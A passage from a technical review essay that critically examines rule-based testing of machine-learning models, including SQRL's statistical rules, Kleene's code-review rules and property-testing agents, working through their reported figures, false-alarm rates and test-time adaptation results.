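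These are percentages of bug reports, not properties, so they can't be compared directly with MR-Coupler's. Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug by applying the 56% to all the reports, but the 56% comes from a sample that excluded the lowest-scoring fifth. If that fifth contained no valid bugs, the overall share would be about 45% and the cost about $12.40.

Some of the properties led to fixes. In NumPy, a widely used numerical library, the agent found a function that sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that should have none. But a property can seem certain from general knowledge and still conflict with what a program is meant to do. One property was that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. The function sometimes returned other weekdays, which the developers explained was intentional because of differences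 between calendars.

### From review comments to rules

In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) studied rules in daily use at a Japanese property technology company. Their system, Kleene, turns programmers' comments on each other's code into written rules, which a language model then applies to new code. These rules are looser than the ones SQRL generates, because applying them takes a language model's judgement.

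Kleene first uses language models to discard comments that seem too specific or not valuable enough. For each remaining comment, it asks a model to review the same code without seeing the comment. If the model makes an equivalent comment in any of up to three attempts, no new rule is needed. Otherwise, Kleene drafts a rule, which must lead a reviewing model to comment on both the original code and an invented example based on the rule's text. Kleene rewrites the draft until it passes both checks, preferring the most general wording that does.

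| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Comment threads collected | 3,579 |
| Threads that passed the first screening | 2,230 |
| Threads that passed the second screening | 961 |
| Threads the model failed to reproduce | 627 |
| Threads with a recorded draft rule | 567 |
| Rules deployed | 544 |
| Deployed rules with an opportunity for use during the study | 464 |
| Rules that a later comment cited | 259 |
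| Rules with a comment that Kleene did not withhold | 195 |
| Rules with a comment followed by a recorded code change | 94 |

The early records are incomplete, so these stages do not form a strict sequence. The 205 rules that no comment cited may still be good, because the situations they describe may never have arisen or the reviewing model may have failed to look up the rules. A code change doesn't prove that a rule was correct, particularly since Kleene sometimes made the change automatically.

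Neither check includes code that the rule should not flag, so neither measures false alarms. A rule to criticise every change could pass both. Asada and colleagues tested for false alarms separately, with five rules and 20 specially written code changes. Ten changes contained a problem the reviewing model should report. The other ten were almost identical, but either the rule did not apply or one of its exceptions did.

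| Information given to the reviewing model | Problems reported, out of 10 | Unwanted requests, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| Original comments | 8 | 6 |
| Extracted rule | 10 | 4 |

The extracted rules helped the model find problems, but it still made four unwanted requests. The experiment is too small to show that the rules work better than the original comments. Developers could run a larger test on past code changes that reviewers accepted without objection. If a rule produced no comments on 100 such changes to which it might apply, they could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on similar changes was below 3%.

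Kleene's rules also contain material that no programmer wrote. Asada and colleagues traced 56 clauses from 12 rules back to the original comments. Only two clauses were explicit in the comments, 38 added something to a corresponding passage, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. Someone who trusts a rule because it came from an experienced colleague might therefore be following advice that the language model added.

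### Whether the check is independent

An automatic check is most useful when it does not make the same mistakes as the language model that proposed the rules. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 rules, of which 300 are invalid, and a checker accepts 90% of the valid rules and 20% of the invalid ones. It keeps 630 valid rules and 60 invalid ones, so 9% of the remaining rules are invalid. If the checker instead makes the same mistakes as the model on half of the invalid rules, it accepts all 150 of those and 20% of the other 150. It then keeps 180 invalid rules, which are 22% of the remaining rules.

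| System | What it tests | What replaces human review of each proposal | Independence from the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART Testing | Prediction models | Accuracy on labelled data | Independent if the data played no part in the proposals |
| AutoMT | Driving models | Questions answered by GPT-4o | Weak, because GPT-4o is also one of the proposers |
| MR-Coupler | Java code | Test results on original and damaged programs | Independent of the language model, but reliant on the original program |
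| Maaz and colleagues' agent | Python code | Test results, then the same model's judgement | Independent when running the test, but not when interpreting a failure |
| Kleene | Code changes | Language models' reviews of two examples | Weak, because one example comes from the rule itself |

AdaTest does not appear in the table because people still filtered its proposals. They judged the proposals independently of the language model, but they had to read them.

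Using a different language model as the checker gives only partial independence, since models can share misconceptions. Asking the same model several times has a similar weakness. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment* notes that methods that detect false statements by looking for inconsistent answers fail when a model repeats the same false statement every time. A second model might well have accepted the property that Easter always falls on a Sunday. Running the code showed that the function sometimes returned another day, but only the developers could explain that they had intended this.

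## What a rule violation shows about a model

An output that breaks a SQRL rule is unusual compared with the training data. It may also be wrong, but a tester can't conclude this from the violation alone, even if the rule meets all three requirements. The tester needs to know how often correct outputs break the same rule.

Wan and Han (2026), in *Strength Is Not Value*, tested a related assumption about rules for finding errors in tables. Each rule states that one or more columns roughly determine another, as a postcode roughly determines a city. Several established measures score how strongly such a rule holds, and people often choose the strongest rules to search for errors. Wan and Han altered cells in three real datasets and recorded which rules found the altered cells, across 513,480 evaluations. For one measure, the correlation between a rule's strength and its precision averaged between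 0.81 and 0.88, depending on the dataset. The correlation with recall, the share of errors a rule finds, was much less stable and sometimes negative. A rule could score above 0.98 out of 1 for strength and still find less than 1% of the errors.

A rule that one column determines another can expose an error only by comparing rows. Suppose a table lists 1,000 customers, each with a different customer number. No number appears twice, so the rule that the customer number determines the city holds perfectly but can't expose a single wrong city. SQRL's 98% measures fit to the data differently, but it gives no more assurance that a rule will find faults.

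### How often flagged outputs are wrong

Naik and colleagues' best evidence that violations indicate faults comes from a rule that sorts "person" boxes by size and limits where each box may end in the image.

| Area of the box (square pixels) | Permitted position of the bottom edge (pixels from the top) |
|---|---|
| Less than 4,172 | 302.6 to 514.1 |
| 4,172 to 13,680.5 | 348.76 to 513.24 |
| 13,680.5 to 47,795.75 | 393.44 to 541.90 |
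| 47,795.75 or more | 407.45 to 764.09 |

Naik and colleagues report that 92% of the predictions that broke this rule were errors. In their example, the box around a person is too large for its position in the image. A person who looked that big would have to be close to the camera, so the box would end lower in the image.

Whether 92% is impressive depends on how often the model is wrong in general. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, work this out for rules that detect a model's errors. Let *P* be the share of a model's "person" predictions that are right, *e* the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and *K* the number of flagged predictions divided by the number of unflagged ones. If a program deletes every flagged prediction, the share that is right changes by

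*K* × [*e* − (1 − *P*)]

The change is positive only if flagged predictions are wrong more often than "person" predictions as a whole. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 "person" boxes and 300 are wrong. Of the 50 boxes that break the rule, 46 are wrong. *K* is 50/950, so the formula gives an improvement of 0.053 × (0.92 − 0.30), or 3.3 percentage points, but the program would also delete four correct boxes. If 92% of all the "person" boxes were wrong, deleting the flagged ones would give no improvement.

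Naik and colleagues do not report how often EfficientPS was wrong about people overall, or how many predictions broke the rule. The number of violations matters because they picked the rule afterwards, using a classifier that showed which rules were most closely associated with errors. Suppose half of all boxes are wrong and each of 252 useless rules flags 12 boxes at random. The chance that at least 11 of a given rule's 12 boxes are wrong is only 0.3%, but if the rules are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one of the 252 will reach 11 out of 12, or about 92%. With several hundred flagged boxes, such a result would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

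*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) used rules to flag suspicious answers that Phi-3, a small language model, gave to mathematics problems. The larger model GPT-4o then corrected the flagged answers. The study tested the types of rule separately and together.

| Rules used | Share of answers flagged | Flagged answers that were wrong | Wrong answers found | Accuracy after correction |
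|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | 38.3% | 48.8% | 74.7% | 87.7% |
| Complexity rules only | 19.8% | 76.1% | 60.2% | 86.0% |

Both rows imply that about 25% of Phi-3's answers were wrong. (In the first row, 0.383 × 0.488 / 0.747 is 0.25.) A flagged answer was about twice as likely as an average one to be wrong with all the rules, and three times as likely with the complexity rules alone. Using all the rules gave slightly better final answers even though more than half of the flags were false alarms, because a false alarm led only to another call to GPT-4o. A person checking the flags would have had almost twice as many to read as with the complexity rules alone.

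### The box around two pedestrians

Rule violations can also reveal faults in outputs that are correct by the usual score. The "person" box around almost two people had a passing overlap score but broke a rule about the shapes of people.

The rule would still miss many boxes with the same fault. For people close to the camera, it requires a box's height-to-width ratio to be above 1.20. If a person's true box has a ratio of 2.5 and the detector makes it 1.9 times as wide as it should be, the ratio falls to 1.32 and the box passes. The rule catches this mistake only if the true ratio is below 1.20 × 1.9, or 2.28. For the most distant people, the lower limit is 0.70, so the true ratio would have to be below 1.33, which is unusual for someone standing up.

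The example shows that a rule can catch a fault the score misses, but not how often this happens. To find out, a tester could take all the boxes that the overlap score accepts and ask people to judge the ones that break a rule and a random sample of the rest.

### Counting violations

The SQRL study's main results are counts of violations. The last column of the table shows how many violations correct outputs would cause if each rule excluded exactly 2% of them.

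| Task | Total violations | Average violations | Expected from correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 26,083 | 389.29 per batch of 4,096 patients | 8 per batch |
| Photographs | 7,716 | 42.62 per batch of 256 images | 7 per batch |
| Street scenes in rain | 8,108 | 16.21 per image | 0.72 per correct box |
| Intensive care | 157,772 | 197.46 per patient | At most 34 per patient |
| Financial sentiment | 578 | 0.59 per sentence | Unknown |

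The expected violation counts for heart disease and photographs are somewhat too low because SQRL set its bounds from few batches. With the average coverage worked out earlier for 67 and 181 batches, correct outputs would cause about 20 violations per batch for heart disease and 11 for photographs, still far fewer than observed. No expected count is available for sentiment because those rules go from scores to a label, so the 2% does not limit their false alarms.

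The number of test batches is unclear. Dividing the total number of violations by the average per batch gives 67 batches for heart disease and 181 for photographs, but an appendix to the study lists only six and nine test batches. Six batches and 400 rules could produce at most 2,400 violations, so the heart disease total must come from more batches. The appendix gives 67 and 181 as the numbers of training batches. Naik and colleagues may have drawn the same number of batches from the test data, or they may have counted violations on the training batches by mistake. If they used the training batches, the counts would not measure how the models behave on new data.

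For sentiment, the average matches the 969 individual test sentences, although the results table lists a sample size of 128. This suggests that SQRL applied the sentiment rules to one sentence at a time.

### Intensive care

The intensive-care count is the easiest to interpret. The limit of 34 is 2% of the 1,680 values in a patient's record, and SAITS produced almost six times that number of violations.

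A good model should produce even fewer than 34 violations. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average of the likely values, and these averages vary less than the values themselves. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve and a model can account for half of its variance. The model's best guesses then have a standard deviation 0.71 times that of the true values, and only 0.1% of them would fall outside bounds that exclude 2% of true values, or about two violations per patient. Unless the unrecorded values differ greatly from the recorded ones, many of the 197 violations must be faults of the model.

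Hardly any of these suspected faults can be confirmed individually. The original records lack about 80% of the values, which leaves roughly 336 per patient. To measure accuracy, Naik and colleagues gave the model 40% of these and compared its output with the other 60%, or about 200 values. If SQRL had checked only those 200, its count of 197 violations would mean that nearly every one broke the rule, so the count probably includes gaps whose true values are unknown. If violations were equally common everywhere, only about 26 of the 197 would concern recorded values.

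The count also ignores how large each mistake is. The top of the Glasgow Coma Scale is 15, so a model that estimates 15.1 for a fully alert patient breaks the rule with an error of only 0.1. In *TorchQL*, Naik and colleagues give two examples from the same records that differ widely in seriousness. In one, the model filled a gap in a patient's temperature with 99, far from the other readings. In the other, it estimated a breathing rate of 38.98 when the true value was 38.95 and the upper bound was 38.97.

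Naik and colleagues suggest that the second rule is a reason to prefer an estimate of 38.92, which is within the bounds, to one of 38.98. But both estimates are 0.03 from the true value, so they are equally accurate. The preference makes sense only if a doctor would act differently at 38.98 than at 38.92, and a statistical bound doesn't guarantee that.

### A rule that the best classifier breaks

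A rule violation is not necessarily evidence of a fault in the model. For heart disease, the model broke 389 of the 400 rules in an average batch, but its AUC was 80.10. This means that in about 80% of cases it gave a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even the best possible classifier can violate rules like these, which compare diagnoses across a whole batch. For example, half of a batch of 1,000 patients might have a trait that makes illness more likely but not certain.

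| | With the trait | Without the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Actually ill | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Called ill by the best classifier | 500 | 0 | 500 |

For the true diagnoses, the statement "if a patient has the trait, the patient is ill" has an F1 score of 2 × 350/(500 + 500), or 0.70. The score would vary randomly between batches of 4,096 patients, with 98% of scores falling between about 0.68 and 0.72, so SQRL would set the bounds there.

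Suppose that a classifier is given only whether each patient has the trait. The most accurate classifier possible then labels everyone with the trait ill and everyone else healthy, because that is the more likely answer in each group. It is right for 700 of the 1,000 patients. But its predictions match the trait exactly, so the F1 score between the two is 1,000/1,000, or 1.00, and the classifier breaks the rule in every batch.

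A classifier could satisfy the rule by predicting illness for a random 70% of the patients with the trait and a random 30% of the others. This would reduce the number of correct diagnoses by 120, to 580.

Converting a probability into a yes or a no causes the problem. If the model instead gave each patient with the trait a 70% probability of illness, and every other patient 30%, the probabilities would add up to 350 in the first group and 150 in the second, as in the data. A tester could therefore calculate the F1 score from the model's probabilities, provided they are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the patients given a probability of 70% are ill.

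This may explain the 389 violations, but it has not been shown for the real model, which used many attributes of each patient. The explanation could be tested, because if it is right, the model's diagnoses should usually exaggerate the links between traits and illness, so traits linked to illness should mostly break the upper bound. Naik and colleagues do not report which bound the model broke, or how many rules the true diagnoses of the test patients would break.

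Batch size also affects the count, because smaller batches have wider bounds. In the example above, the bounds are about 0.02 on either side of 0.70 for batches of 4,096, but they would be about 0.08 for batches of 256, the size used for photographs. A model that shifted the average score by 0.05 would break the rule in practically every large batch but in only about 21% of the small ones. This could help explain why the heart-disease model broke 97% of its rules and the photograph classifier only 13%. Naik and colleagues attribute the difference to heart disease having 200 rules per class and photographs only 20, but having more rules could explain a higher number of violations, not a higher percentage.

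The 389 violations are also not independent evidence. Naik and colleagues found that up to 2% of their generated logic rules were redundant, but non-redundant rules can still share attributes. A model that overestimates the link between age and heart disease may break dozens of rules that mention age.

### From KITTI to Cityscapes and rain

Naik and colleagues learned their object rules from KITTI and then tested EfficientPS on three sets of street scenes. Mean average precision did not correspond to the number of rule violations.

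| Test images | Number of images | Violations per image | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 200 | 7.80 | 44.23 |
| Cityscapes | 500 | 15.34 | 56.15 |
| Cityscapes with added rain | 500 | 16.21 | 25.49 |

They conclude that the model's predictions become less consistent with the training data when the test data come from a different source. The counts support this, but the predictions could have changed because the model got worse or because the scenes or camera were different.

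*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports that Cityscapes images contain notably more people and vehicles on average than KITTI images. At 0.72 violations per correct box, a detector with no errors would average about 7.9 violations on images with 11 boxes and 15.1 on images with 21, very close to the observed numbers. Naik and colleagues don't report the number of boxes per image or the violations by hand-drawn boxes, and the front page of BrachioLab's code for the study doesn't list these counts either. The published figures are therefore not enough to determine how many violations were false alarms.

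Differences between the cameras could also cause false alarms. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques Applied to Semantic Segmentation* (2017) lists Cityscapes images as 2,048 by 1,024 pixels and those of one KITTI subset as 1,226 by 370. An object that takes up the same share of both images has different measurements in pixels. Of the 36 rules for each class, all but the simple rule about aspect ratio use at least one size or position in pixels.

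Naik and colleagues may have resized the images before learning rules from them. Their rule about the size and position of people allows a bottom edge 764 pixels from the top, which is impossible in an image 370 pixels high. Enlarging a KITTI image proportionally to the width of a Cityscapes image would not explain the number, because the result would be only about 618 pixels high. Stretching the image to 2,048 by 1,024 pixels would explain it, but would increase every height-to-width ratio by about two thirds, so rules learned from such images would be wrong for undistorted ones. The printed rule may instead have come from Cityscapes.

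It is also odd for a model trained on KITTI to score 12 points higher on Cityscapes than on KITTI. The Cityscapes images may be easier by this measure. The researchers describe the model as trained on KITTI, but public versions of EfficientPS exist for both datasets, so they might have used the Cityscapes version for this test.

A tester could separate these explanations by applying the rules to the hand-drawn boxes in each dataset. If those boxes broke the rules more often in Cityscapes than in KITTI, the scenes or the camera would be the cause. Any further increase among the model's boxes would be due to the model.

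The rainy images allow a cleaner comparison because they are existing pictures with synthetic rain added, as *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) describes. The streets, the camera and the ground-truth boxes stay the same, so only the model's response to the rain can change the number of violations. Mean average precision fell by 55%, but violations rose by only 6%.

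Missed objects could explain this, because a box the detector never draws breaks no rules. Suppose each correct box breaks 0.72 rules on average and each wrong box breaks 1.5. If the detector draws 17 correct boxes and 2 wrong ones per image in clear weather, the expected number of violations is 17 × 0.72 + 2 × 1.5, or 15.2. If it draws only 10 correct boxes and 6 wrong ones in rain, the expected number is 16.2. The detector misses 7 more objects in rain and makes three times as many false detections, but the count rises by only about one.

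Rain still affects newer detectors. In supplementary experiments for *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), a pretrained detector called DINO Teacher performed worse as the synthetic rain on Cityscapes images grew heavier. A developer who monitored such a detector only by counting its rule violations might miss the decline.

### Adapting a model to the rules

Naik and colleagues also used the rules to change the models. Their method, test-time adaptation, adjusts a trained model on the test data without using the correct answers. It needs a loss, a number that the adjustment tries to reduce. For a two-sided rule with bounds *a* and *b*, the loss is zero if the output satisfies the rule, and otherwise

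loss = min{(*a* − φ(X)) × (*b* − φ(X)), 1}

Outside the bounds, the two factors have the same sign, so their product is positive and increases with distance from them. For the rule that a car's aspect ratio lies between 0.07 and 2.77, a ratio of 3.0 gives (−2.93) × (−0.23), or 0.67. The program averages the loss over all the rules.

Capping the loss at 1 prevents very large losses, but it can also remove the information that the adjustment needs. One part of a car rule allows widths between 20.22 and 1,655.17 pixels. A box 1,656 pixels wide exceeds the upper bound by less than a pixel, but the product is about 1,358, so its loss is 1, the same as for a box 1,800 pixels wide. Making either box slightly narrower would not change its loss, so the program gets no signal that narrower is better. Rules about pixels would therefore have almost no effect unless the program first rescaled the widths,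 which the published formula does not do.

SQRL changes only the batch-normalization layers of a model. Such a layer shifts and rescales the numbers passing through a neural network so that they have a standard average and spread, then applies a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. SQRL repeats four steps:

1. It draws a random mini-batch from the test data and runs the model on it.
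2. It calculates the average loss over the rules.
3. If the loss is above zero, it works out how each parameter of the batch-normalization layers affects the loss.
4. It changes those parameters slightly to reduce the loss and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

The table compares the reduction in violations with the change in performance. It also gives the best performance among the other adaptation methods in the study, none of which used the rules.

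| Task and measure | Fewer violations with SQRL | Performance before | After SQRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (AUC) | 38.1% | 80.10 | 80.12 | 80.10 |
| Photographs (accuracy) | 22.2% | 80.47 | 80.51 | 80.51 |
| Street scenes in rain (mean average precision) | 31.4% | 25.49 | 27.01 | 25.70 |
| Cityscapes (mean average precision) | 6.1% | 56.15 | 56.91 | 57.13 |
| KITTI (mean average precision) | 0.1% | 44.23 | 44.27 | 44.84 |
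| Intensive care (squared error × 10⁻³, lower is better) | 68.7% | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Financial sentiment (accuracy) | 15.7% | 84.02 | 86.08 | 86.08 |

The first column is weak evidence of improvement because it counts the same violations that SQRL was used to reduce. The performance measures, which don't depend on the rules, improved substantially for intensive care and somewhat for rainy streets and sentiment. For sentiment, the gain was 20 more correct sentences out of 969. Performance on the other tasks barely changed.

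Intensive care probably benefited most because its rules set bounds on the quantity that the model predicts. If the true value lies within the bounds and the estimate lies outside, moving the estimate to the nearest bound always reduces the error. Suppose a patient's temperature is 37 degrees, the model estimates 42, and the upper bound is 40. Moving the estimate to 40 reduces the squared error from 25 to 9. A program could remove every violation this way without adapting the model. Naik and colleagues do not compare their method with this correction, so it is unclear how much the adaptation adds.

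The heart-disease result shows that rule violations and performance can be only loosely connected. After adaptation, the model broke about 148 fewer rules per batch, but its AUC rose by only 0.02. AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If the adaptation mostly lowered every patient's risk score by a similar amount, fewer patients would count as ill and many F1 scores would change, but the order would stay almost the same. This might explain why so many violations disappeared without the model becoming any better at recognising the disease.

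Adaptation can even make a model's predictions worse. When Naik and colleagues let SQRL adjust the whole heart-disease model rather than just part of it, violations fell by 30.6%, but AUC dropped from 80.10 to 71.17. Measuring AUC requires labelled data, so a developer without any would have seen only the drop in violations.

A model can improve with little change in its rule violations. Conjugate PL, which trains a model on labels derived from the model's own predictions, reduced the intensive-care error from 7.7 to 5.6. This was 84% of SQRL's improvement, although violations fell by only 12.7%. On clear Cityscapes images, Conjugate PL scored higher than SQRL while removing just 0.2% of the violations.

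Even when a violation correctly identifies a fault, the right answer may remain unknown. Shakarian and colleagues observed in earlier studies that detecting errors seemed easier than correcting them, and their explanation applies here too. Suppose that a rule flags 100 boxes labelled "rider", of which 40 contain riders, 25 contain pedestrians and 35 contain neither. The label is wrong for 60 of the boxes, so the rule is useful for detecting errors. But changing all 100 labels to "person" would leave only 25 correct, so without further information "rider" is still the best guess for each box.

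### Later uses of SQRL

No one appears to have independently replicated SQRL's counts from 2024 to 2026, although Naik and colleagues wrote that they intended to test the rules more widely on modern models.

*TorchQL*, a 2024 paper from the same group as SQRL, used part of SQRL's method to set a rule for intensive-care records. The rule was that a measurement should not jump too far from one hour to the next. The researchers had no medical threshold, so they collected the differences between consecutive recorded values and used the 99th percentile as the limit, citing SQRL for the approach.

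*TorchQL* also measured how well rules of this kind found errors. Naik and colleagues hid 20% of the recorded values at random, had the model fill them in, and checked the results against seven rules based on the smoothness of measurements over time. The rules flagged 40% of the erroneous values, and these accounted for 54% of the total error. The average error they caught was therefore about 1.8 times as large as the average error they missed, which suits a tester looking for absurd outputs. The researchers did not report how many of the flagged values were false alarms.
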